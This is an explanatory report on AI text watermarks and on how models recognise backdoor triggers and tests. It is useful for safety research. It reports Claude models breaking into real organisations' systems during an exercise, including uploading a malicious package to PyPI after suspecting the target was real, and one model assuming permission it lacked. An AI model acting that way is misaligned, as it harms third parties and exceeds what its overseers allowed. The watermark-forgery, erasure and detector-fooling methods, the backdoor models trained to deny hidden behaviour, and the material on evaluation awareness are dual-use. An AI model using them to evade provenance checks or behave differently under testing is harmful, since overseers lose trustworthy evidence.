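The publisher should also define "cheaply" and "still useful" with numbers. Zhang and colleagues set a reasonable standard by assuming a thief who wants to keep more than 90% of the model's accuracy and spend less than 10% of the original training cost. By that standard, a fingerprint passes if it disappears only when the model loses half its ability. The publisher should repeat each removal with several random seeds and training settings and judge the trigger by the worst result, because a thief can try many times and keep the best copy.

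## Testing whether a watermark can be read, forged or erased

Unlike the other triggers, which the model responds to, a watermark is a signal the model emits. A separate program, the detector, responds to it. An attacker needs only the output, not the model's weights or an account with its provider.

An outsider might learn the watermark's hidden pattern, add it to text the model did not write, or remove it from the model's own text. A designer has to test each attack separately, because protecting against one can make another easier.

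### The green-list test

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed watermarking text by biasing that draw. Before each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a function whose output looks random. The software uses the output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every position, so readers don't see any particular words being favoured. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by recomputing the lists and counting the green tokens.

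Suppose each green list contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary and the text has $T$ tokens. For a person writing without the key, each token is green with probability $\gamma$, like the toss of a weighted coin. The expected number of green tokens is $\gamma T$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}$. If the detector counts $G$ green tokens, its score is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

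If half the vocabulary is on each list, a text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector finds 140, then $z$ is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. About one human text in 100 million would score that high. If rewriting cuts the count to 120, $z$ falls to about 2.8, which happens by chance in roughly one text in 400. A detector that allows one false alarm in 1,000 human texts would no longer flag the text.

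Replacing 50 tokens spread through the text would be enough to remove those 20 green tokens. A replacement token has a 50% chance of being green, compared with 70% for the original. Replacing a token also changes the lists for the next token, whose chance of being green falls to 50% too. Each isolated replacement therefore removes 0.4 green tokens on average.

Short texts are hard to test because, for a fixed share of green tokens, $z$ grows with the square root of the length. If 70% of the tokens are green, an unedited passage of 50 tokens scores only 2.8.

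### Tournament sampling and Claude's watermark

Favouring green tokens changes how often the model uses them. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini, can avoid this on average. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes it as a knockout tournament. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens to make a seed. It then draws a pool of candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. In each round, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a new random bit, 0 or 1. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

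A tournament of $m$ rounds needs $2^m$ candidates, which for 30 rounds is more than a billion. The software can calculate the result without drawing them. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

$$p'_w=p_w\,(1+g_w-r)$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability of token $w$ before the round, $p'_w$ is its probability afterwards, $g_w$ is its bit, and $r$ is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. If only "overcast" has a bit of 1, then $r$ is 0.5 and the probability of "overcast" rises to 75%. A seed that gives only "grey" a 1 would raise the probability of "grey" by the same amount, so averaged over many seeds, both words keep their original 50%. Researchers call a watermark with this property non-distortionary.

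To check a text, the detector recalculates the bits of each token in every round. The simplest score is their average, which should be about 0.5 for text without the watermark. In a watermarked text, the expected bit in a given round is

$$\frac{3-C}{4}$$

where $C$ is the chance that two tokens drawn at random in that round are the same. Two equally likely words give $C=0.5$ and an expected bit of 0.625. If only one word is possible, $C$ is 1 and the expected bit is 0.5, so the tournament leaves no trace. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) notes that $C$ tends to rise from round to round, so each extra round adds less to the signal.

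According to Omidi and colleagues, DeepMind's tests detected 85% of watermarked 400-token texts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. For 50-token texts, the best detection rate was around 30%.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. This method uses a key and the few preceding words to make choices that would otherwise depend on a random number. It adds no hidden characters and doesn't identify the user. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that Anthropic has not disclosed the settings, so outsiders can't assume that published test results apply to Claude.

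The weak spots Anthropic describes follow from the mathematics. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one next word is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Computer code has many such places. If a person asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it.

Anthropic has since extended the watermark to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six of them may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses tokens. A tester therefore has to check the watermark at every setting customers can choose, not only the default.

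### Learning the pattern and forging it

An attacker can learn part of a watermark without finding the key by collecting many outputs from the watermarked model and comparing them with ordinary text. If a token follows certain words more often in the outputs, it is probably on the green list after those words. With enough of these guesses, the attacker can write text that the detector accepts as watermarked, or replace tokens to remove the watermark. As with trigger extraction, the attacker only needs something that has the same effect as the original secret.

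In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues described an attack they called "watermark stealing". According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, they could both forge and remove watermarks more than 80% of the time after spending less than $50 on queries, even though researchers had considered the targeted schemes secure.

How hard these attacks are depends heavily on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses, because an attacker has to learn the pattern separately for each combination of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible pairs and 33 trillion possible triples, although most never occur in real text. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested attacks of this kind on Meta's TextSeal watermark. The attacks put a false mark on most human-written texts when the watermark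 depended on two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three.

When a watermark depends on more preceding tokens, each edit disrupts the pattern at more positions. Lengthening the context to prevent stealing therefore makes the watermark easier to erase.

An attacker can also forge a watermark by training a second model on the watermarked model's outputs. The second model learns the watermark's statistical pattern along with the style, so it can write new text that appears to come from the first. *DITTO* (2025) describes this attack, which needs only black-box access, and reports that an attacker can strengthen the forged signal considerably without a noticeable loss of quality.

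*RLSpoofer* (2026) argues that earlier forgery attacks are too inefficient, and depend on too many assumptions, to measure how well a watermark resists forgery in practice. *MarkSec* (2026) compared attacks under the same conditions and found that which one appeared strongest depended on the type of watermark, the attacker's access and the text quality required. A single success rate is therefore of little use to a designer without those details. For example, an attack that removes every watermark but produces bad prose would not threaten most providers.

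The simplest forgery is the piggyback attack, which does not require the attacker to learn the watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) studied this attack, in which someone changes a few words of a genuine watermarked text to make it false or offensive. In the 200-token example, replacing one token would lower the average score only from 5.66 to 5.60, but it could reverse the meaning of a medical instruction. Any watermark that survives light editing has this weakness, because the detector measures a pattern across the whole text and not its meaning.

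*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* proposes pairing a robust watermark with a fragile one that breaks when someone makes a small edit. If the robust watermark is present and the fragile one is damaged, somebody has probably altered the text. But a copy editor would leave the same evidence as a forger, so the result shows only that the text needs a closer look.

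### Why a false mark can do more harm

A missing watermark is weak evidence about where a text came from, because the text may come from a person, a model without a watermark, or a watermarked model whose output somebody rewrote. A false watermark, however, gives the reader a specific reason to blame someone.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a watermarked model wrote 1,000. With a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 850 of the machine-written essays and 90 of the other 9,000. Almost one in ten of the accused students is innocent, even though nobody has forged a watermark. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but do much less against forgery, because a good forger can aim for the score of a genuine watermarked text.

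The accused student would also find it hard to challenge the result without access to the detector. If the detector misses a watermarked essay, the university can still use any other evidence it has. For a spam filter, a missed mark can do more harm than a false detection, because it may let through thousands of messages, while a false detection may only delay a single email.

Forgery can harm the provider too. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attackers adding hate speech to watermarked text so that the provider appears responsible for it.

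Even a genuine mark doesn't prove who wrote a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* describes a press release that a person wrote and Claude only tidied or translated. Anthropic says that a detected mark is not fully conclusive. A university or employer should treat one as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of misconduct.

### Erasing a text watermark

Ordinary paraphrasing removes the watermark from most texts. Milis and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer 1,000 open-ended questions, with answers averaging 360 tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model then paraphrased the answers without any information about the watermark. Across four variants of two watermarks, this removed the mark from 70% to 95% of the texts, while replacing 10% of the words at random places removed it from only 1.5% to 34%.

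The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals on an automatic similarity measure. That measure can miss a changed fact or an awkward sentence, so testers should also have people compare a sample with the originals. Still, the results leave little doubt that an attacker can remove these watermarks cheaply when exact wording doesn't matter.

Tools for removing Claude's watermark appeared within days of its introduction. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one had passed 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars measure interest, not whether a tool works. Milis and colleagues examined a tool by the developer Guillaume Meyer that cleans up unusual characters and then has a language model rewrite the text. The first step is unnecessary because the watermark contains no hidden characters, and the second is ordinary paraphrasing.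 If the rewriting model has its own watermark, the new text will presumably carry that one instead.

#### The layer inflation attack

Omidi and colleagues found a different weakness in SynthID-Text when the detector uses the plain average of the bits. Adding rounds to the tournament helps at first, but eventually all the surviving candidates are the same word, and each further round adds noise without any signal. On Gemma-7B, the detection rate for 100-token texts rose from 4% with one round to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100.

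Their layer inflation attack tries to add rounds from outside. For every token, the attacker sends the same prompt to the watermarked model 32 times, runs five more rounds among the 32 answers using new random bits, and keeps the winner. On 1,000 prompts whose outputs the detector had correctly flagged, the attack cut the detection rate to 5% on GPT-2B, zero on Gemma-7B and 1% on Mistral-7B.

The explanation for this drop seems incomplete. Extra rounds with unrelated bits should leave each word's probability unchanged on average, for the same reason that SynthID-Text is non-distortionary, so the original detector's score should barely change. But the average score fell from 0.548 to 0.486, below the 0.5 expected of text with no watermark. Added noise could move the score towards 0.5 but not consistently below it, so something else in the test probably contributed.

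The attack is also expensive. A text of 100 tokens takes 3,200 requests, while a paraphrase takes one.

The published results on the layer inflation attack cover only SynthID-Text detectors that use the plain average. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, in the version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, therefore goes too far in describing the attack as completely breaking SynthID-Text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that SynthID-Text's designers had already called the plain average suboptimal and offered a weighted average that counts the earlier rounds more heavily. Omidi and colleagues also proved that extra rounds never reduce detection with the more complex Bayesian score. A provider can therefore avoid this weakness by choosing a different score, although that does not stop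 paraphrasing.

#### Why no watermark can resist every editor

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues define a strong watermark as one that nobody with limited computing power can erase without noticeably damaging the output. They argue that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can erase any watermark without knowing the key or even the method.

Their attack changes the text in many small steps. At each step, the attacker rewrites a short part and keeps the change if the result is still a good answer to the original prompt. Otherwise, the attacker tries another change. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers that such changes can reach. A detector with a low false-alarm rate flags few unmarked good answers, so it probably won't flag this one. In the green-list example, the count would drift from 140 towards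 100.

The argument assumes that the attacker can judge quality and that the process can move among good answers through small changes in a reasonable time. Both assumptions are plausible for an essay or a product description, which has many acceptable wordings that a language model can judge. They are less plausible for a long technical proof, where a small change can introduce an error that the attacker doesn't notice. If only a few answers are acceptable, the attacker may have no acceptable alternative to move to, but such text can hardly carry a watermark.

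The result rules out a watermark that survives every determined attacker under these assumptions. A watermark may still survive a student changing a few adjectives, and a provider may still be able to catch people who don't try to hide. A provider should therefore state how much editing its watermark can survive rather than call it impossible to remove.

#### The disputed claim about images

SynthID also has a version for images, which marks the pixels. In April 2026, Google denied a public claim that someone had reverse-engineered it. Finding a recurring pattern in marked images would not settle the dispute, because the detector may rely on other parts of the signal.

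A convincing test would apply the claimed method to new images and run Google's own detector on them before and after. It would also compare the result with ordinary blurring or compression that causes the same visible damage, since those might remove some marks too. Forgery needs a separate test on unmarked photographs. A successful attack on the image version would reveal little about Claude's watermark, which relies on word choices.

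### The detector dilemma

Publishing a detector lets anyone check a suspicious text without having to trust the provider or ask it for help, but it also lets attackers check their edits. Milis and colleagues measured how much access to the detector helps an attacker. The table gives success rates across the same four watermark variants, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | No detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector scores every token |
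|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by paraphrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

An attacker with access to a yes-or-no detector mainly learns when to stop editing. This makes the watermark somewhat easier to remove, with less damage to the text, but forgery still succeeds at close to the rate expected by chance. A detector that scores every token is far more dangerous because it shows the attacker exactly which tokens to change. Publishing one overall score is nearly as bad, since an attacker can estimate a token's contribution by changing it and seeing how the score moves.

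The forgery figures for attackers without access to the detector don't cover stealing or piggybacking. Keeping the detector secret doesn't prevent those attacks because they don't need it.

#### Limits on the number of checks

A provider can also limit how many texts each person may check. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker who submits 1,000 unrelated human texts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the detector wrongly flags. Under a limit of 20 checks a day, submitting them all takes 50 days. The limit does much less to stop someone removing the mark from one essay, because they usually need to try only a handful of paraphrases. An attacker with many accounts can avoid the limit unless the provider verifies who they are.

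Anthropic's text detector is still in a private preview. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply for access, as can some businesses that need it to meet their legal duties. Anthropic plans to expand access over time. Restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can use the detector, but it also means an ordinary person accused of using Claude can't independently check the accusation.

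#### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise with two keys. For each token, the software chooses one of the keys at random. The provider publishes a detector for the first key and keeps the second key private. In an untouched text, the two signals should be about equally strong. A forger who uses the public detector strengthens only the public signal, so the provider can detect the imbalance. Erasing the public signal creates the opposite imbalance.

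The private check caught most forgeries by attackers who didn't allow for it. More careful attackers changed just enough words to pass the main test while limiting the imbalance. The best of these attacks fooled a public detector that scored every token 99.9% of the time and got past both private checks 45% of the time.

Milis and colleagues describe the remaining risk as "real but bounded", but a 45% success rate is far too high if a university or court uses the mark as evidence against someone. A provider that adopts this design should publish only a yes-or-no answer, and anyone making a serious accusation should also ask for the private check. Even then, a piggyback forgery could pass, because random small edits weaken both signals about equally.

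#### Signatures in text and in metadata

A digital signature could in principle remove the dilemma, because anyone can check it but only the key holder can make it. However, it is hard to store a signature in plain text that people will edit. Milis and colleagues report that existing designs either work only if an unbroken stretch of the text is left unedited or are impractical when the model has few choices of wording. They conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time.

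Providers can put the signature in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use, defines how to do this. Anthropic attaches such a record, called a Content Credential, to supported files that Claude produces, and offers a free tool for checking it. Forging the record requires a valid signing key, which is much harder to obtain than a statistical pattern is to imitate.

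The metadata record is easy to remove and is often lost by accident. Taking a screenshot, changing the file format or saving the file again can delete it. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, prefers C2PA for images but points out that text loses its metadata when someone pastes it into an email. Anthropic therefore uses a watermark for text and metadata for files.

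| Method | Who can check | Main forgery risk | Main way to lose the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-key detector | The provider and organisations it approves | Learned patterns and piggybacking | Paraphrasing |
| Public yes-or-no detector with a rate limit | Anyone, within the limit | The same, plus a slow search for false alarms | Paraphrasing, with feedback on when to stop |
| Split-key detector | Anyone for one half, the provider for both | Careful edits that keep the halves balanced | Paraphrasing |
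| Publicly verifiable signature in the text | Anyone | Theft of the signing key | Often quite small edits |
| Signed C2PA metadata | Anyone | Theft of the signing key | Screenshots, conversion or copying |

The methods work best together on images and other media, where a file can carry both signed metadata and a watermark. The metadata gives strong evidence while it stays attached to the file, and the watermark may survive a screenshot. For plain text, a provider has to choose mainly among the methods in the first three rows.

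### What European law requires

Much of the recent interest in watermarks comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark artificially generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read and detect. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

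The duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the same dates in its account of the Digital Omnibus, the amendments to the AI Act that EU lawmakers adopted in July. Both dates have passed, so the duty now covers old and new systems.

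Providers can choose whether to sign the code of practice, though the duty itself is binding. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. A provider that doesn't sign must convince national authorities that its own methods are adequate.

On robustness, the code asks signatories to decide which attacks are plausible given the type of content, the type of mark and how people will use it. It encourages standard security practices, such as rate limits, to protect both the marks and the detectors. Signatories should also update their threat assessments frequently. Because the choice of attacks is largely left to the provider, a provider could make a weak watermark look strong by testing it only against light editing.

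Edwards argues that removal tools such as Meyer's do not put Anthropic in breach of Article 50, because the law requires only what is technically feasible. Article 50 also places the duty to mark content on providers, so it doesn't forbid an independent developer from releasing a removal tool, although the provider's terms of service might. This reading seems sound, because no existing text watermark would comply if providers had to guarantee that nobody could remove their marks.

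The code is more specific about metadata than about watermarks. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers have to sign and time-stamp metadata so that tampering can be detected. IPTC, which develops metadata standards for the news industry, adds that signatories must keep existing marks where feasible when their systems transform other people's content. They must also forbid users from deliberately stripping metadata. This rule gives a provider grounds to act against a customer who breaks it, but it doesn't affect the many programs that routinely delete metadata.

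The code also exempts passages under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to United Nations University. The cut-off is reasonable because even a strong green-list signal is hard to distinguish from chance in a much shorter text. However, it also means that many emails, reviews and social media posts can go unmarked.

A provider that wants to show its watermark is robust should publish detection rates for several lengths of text, before and after paraphrasing, translation and light editing. It should report false alarm rates separately for text written entirely by people and for human writing that a model has only corrected. Forgery tests should cover stolen patterns and piggybacking, and should include an attacker with the same detector access as the public. Anthropic and Google have not published such results for their current text watermarks, so a buyer should ask for the results before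 relying on either watermark.

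## Checking whether the model recognises its own triggers and tests

A safety trigger can also fail because of the model's own abilities. A model that can state its access key may reveal it to a user who asks the right question, and one that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

It is easy to take evidence of one ability for evidence of another, so a tester should check four separately.

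| Ability | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Responding to a trigger | Compare the model's behaviour with and without the trigger |
| Reporting that a trigger exists | Leave the trigger out, ask whether anything unusual changes the model's behaviour, and ask a copy with no trigger the same |
| Naming the trigger | Ask for the trigger, then try the answer on the model |
| Choosing to act differently because of it | Change only the evidence about the trigger or test, and see whether the model's decisions change |

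A model can respond to a trigger without any self-knowledge. The road-sign network in *BadNets* responded to a sticker but had no way to report anything. Adversarial training made some backdoored models recognise their triggers more precisely, but this is also evidence only about responding. Choice is the hardest of the four to demonstrate, since every backdoored model behaves differently when its trigger is present. A tester has to show, for example by rewording the cue, that the change is caused by the cue's meaning and not by a memorised string.

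### Reporting a backdoor without naming the trigger

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, without describing it. The models could often describe the behaviour when asked. Models that had learned the behaviour as a backdoor could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not state the trigger.

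The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. Backdoor training teaches the model to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, but not to infer the trigger from the behaviour. Adding copies of the training examples with question and answer swapped is a partial remedy. This helped Betley and colleagues' larger models, but their test was fairly lenient. They showed the model a bad answer, asked it to write a prompt that could have produced it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt.

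A model's ability to report even that it has a backdoor may depend heavily on the model and its training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) repeated the task with a backdoor for risky choices. Its models scored poorly on the test questions compared with those of Betley and colleagues, although one training method did produce the conditional behaviour. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that this kind of self-knowledge is easy to induce but specific to each subject area, so a model that reports one behaviour accurately may fail to report another.

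A model can also report a general tendency that has no trigger. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that versions of GPT-4.1 with harmful fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself. Such self-ratings could help an auditor, but they don't show whether a model could give away a key.

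### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backdoored models to name their triggers in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They used Llama-3.1-8B for four backdoors and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for a fifth. They first fine-tuned each model on its poisoned data plus the same examples with question and answer swapped, but this step achieved very little by itself. They scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger, and the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 in one model and 0.042 in another.

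The next stage was reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The model receives a request that it should refuse, with no trigger in it, along with an explanation of what a backdoor is. It reasons about what its trigger might be and proposes a candidate $s$. The trainer adds $s$ to ten other requests, sends them to a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and has another model judge the answers. The reward is

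$$R(s)=\frac{E(s)+E(s)\,L(s)}{2}$$

where $E(s)$ is the share of the ten requests on which the candidate worked. $L(s)$ is a length score that is 1 for a single token and falls as the candidate gets longer. A one-token candidate that always works earns 1, a 20-token candidate that always works earns about 0.76, and one that never works earns nothing. Good candidates are rare at first, so the trainer also stores the best ones and keeps reusing them. When Shen and colleagues left out this store in one run, the correct trigger came up 13 times but the model never settled on it.

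After this training, the best of five guesses scored between about 0.54 and 1 across the five backdoors. The lowest score understates the model's success, because that backdoor's trigger was ten copies of one character and the model proposed five copies, which also worked. In four of the five cases the reward jumped suddenly, in one of them within about 20 training steps.

Shen and colleagues then retrained the models to behave safely when the recovered triggers were present, and separately built a filter that checks incoming prompts for those triggers.

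| Backdoor | Attack success before retraining | After | Accuracy of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignoring limits set by the system prompt | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Answering harmful requests, planted with harmless examples | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Producing gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Writing insecure code | 53.6% | 0% | 100% |

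The retraining worsened performance on a test for needless refusals, lowering scores by 10 points for the system-prompt backdoor and by 16 for the one planted with harmless examples.

These results do not show that an outsider can get an ordinary model to reveal its key. Shen and colleagues had first used the swapped examples to train the models to write prompts containing the trigger, and the reinforcement learning failed when they skipped that stage. Someone who has only downloaded the weights doesn't have those examples. The reward also lets the trainer search by trial and error, so the final answer may come as much from testing candidates as from anything the model could already report. The method suits a provider that holds a customer's suspicious training data and can guess what kind of behaviour to look for. A designer could still use it as a severe test of a protective key by running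 it on a copy of the locked model, with and without the swapped examples, and counting how often a working key appears.

### Adapters that report hidden behaviour

Other researchers train a model to describe whatever it has learned, so auditors don't have to guess the behaviour first. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and attached it to models that weren't used in its training. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to deny their hidden behaviours, an auditing agent with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

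The adapter was better at describing behaviours than the conditions that set them off. Nine of the test models answered harmful requests if the user wrote them in a cipher. For seven of the nine, at least one report correctly described the model as answering harmful requests, but no report mentioned the cipher. This omission resembles the reversal curse. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to produce.

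The adapter can miss hidden behaviours, and it also describes behaviours that the model has not learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. The adapter always identified a model that added French phrases when the prompt contained some French, but it never identified one that switched to French after a rare token. Across all eight models, 59% of its responses described a distinctive behaviour that the model had not learned. The figure fell to 29% with their own adapter, which they train separately for each suspect model using that model's fine-tuning data.

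The researchers counted a report as correct if it described the behaviour, such as "I switch to French", even if it left out the trigger. The results therefore don't measure whether a model can name its trigger, but they do suggest that its reports reflect what it has learned. When the researchers tested the model at successive stages of training, it gave a correct report on at most 8% of their questions before it had acquired the French backdoor, and on over 50% afterwards.

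### Audit modes and confessions

An audit mode is a state, switched on by a cue from the auditor, in which a model is supposed to report honestly on itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one that the company trained into a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message requests a report. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate model rewards the report only for honesty. The report doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated on a task.

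In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so if the model had broken instructions in 20% of them, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI says that most missed confessions came from confusion, often because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that can't recognise its own backdoor could fail in the same way. A confession also covers only the latest answer, so it would not reveal a trigger absent from the conversation.

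*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit trigger string. After the main model finishes its answer, the software switches on an adapter and adds a special token and an instruction to review the answer honestly. The adapter is off while the main model answers, so training it as a reviewer can't change the answers. The researchers tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that another team had trained to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system and to deny doing so. The reviewer flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama model reading the same answers flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited a flaw, so the reviewer was probably using information inside the model. However, the researchers trained each version only once and reported results from the best of several instructions.

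An attacker can also target the reviewer. In 30 attempts to jailbreak only the main model, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer succeeded after about four attempts. One extra sentence in the instruction protected a Qwen model through 50 further attempts but made no difference to a Gemma model. Dietz and colleagues did not test models that behave well only because they detect training or testing.

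#### Could the cue become a sign of a test?

If auditors always announce an audit at the start of a session, a model could learn to behave well only when the announcement is present. This cue would work like any other backdoor trigger, and the audit would measure only the triggered behaviour. Both OpenAI and Dietz and colleagues reduce this risk by sending the cue after the answer, when it is too late to change it. The model's report can still depend on who it expects to read it. In tests on Claude Mythos 5, described more fully below, Anthropic found that the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, which rose to 27% when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answer.

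A designer can test whether the model recognises a cue by giving it the same tasks with the cue before the answer, after it, or not at all, and having someone who can't see the cue judge the answers. If violations are rarer when the cue comes first, the cue is changing the behaviour it was meant to reveal. Distinguishing a 5% violation rate from a 2% one takes about 600 tasks in each condition. The designer should also vary the cue's wording, since a model might learn the meaning of an audit request as well as its exact text.

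### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique piece of text that the makers of a test put in its published files. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, has one. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it probably trained on text that contained it.

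Asking a model to complete a test's canary string can help show whether it has seen the test questions, but the result isn't conclusive. People often copy the questions without the string, so a model may have seen them even if it can't complete the string. It may also have learned the string from a discussion of the test without seeing the questions.

Test makers don't intend the canary string to change a model's behaviour, but a model whose training data often included it beside test questions could learn to associate the two. Leaving the string in a prompt might then let the model recognise the test. Testers should keep the string in the stored file but remove it before sending the question. They can measure its effect by adding it to a random half of a set of ordinary requests and comparing the answers.

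### How well models recognise tests

Models can often recognise a test even when nothing marks it as one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the exact purpose of alignment tests when shown their transcripts. Claude 3 Opus had remarked, unprompted, on being tested during an information-retrieval task.

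Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether conversations were tests or real use. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen test was rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model may distinguish tests from deployment internally without saying so when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this distinction in six open models from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes were trained to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and the best one for each model scored above 0.7 on the same scale. The activations therefore contain information about the difference, but the model may not use it. Test questions tend to look different from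 ordinary requests, so a probe may partly detect style. A tester can check this by training a second classifier on the text alone.

A model that is fairly good at recognising tests will still make many mistakes in real use, where tests are rare. Suppose a model classifies 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations are tests, it would correctly identify 80 of them and mistake 1,980 real conversations for tests. About 96% of its "test" judgements would be wrong. If the model took fewer precautions whenever it thought it was being tested, these mistakes could do more harm than faking good behaviour during tests.

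### Mistaking real systems for a simulation

Something similar happened in cybersecurity tests of Claude. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Four Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that the models had acted on the mistaken belief that they were still in the exercise. In September, after a closer investigation, it withdrew that explanation as too simple.

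In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received from the systems it contacted, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of real systems. During the incident, however, the model had clearly described only about 1% of the evidence that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real.

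Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the network was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often, in roughly 45% of runs. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs. Anthropic warns that reruns may exaggerate bad behaviour because the model is continuing something it has already started. They are still unusually direct evidence that a model can recognise that a target might be real without acting differently, because only the evidence about the surroundings changed.

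Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. A model that perfectly distinguishes tests from real use could therefore still do harm if it doesn't also check what it has permission to do.
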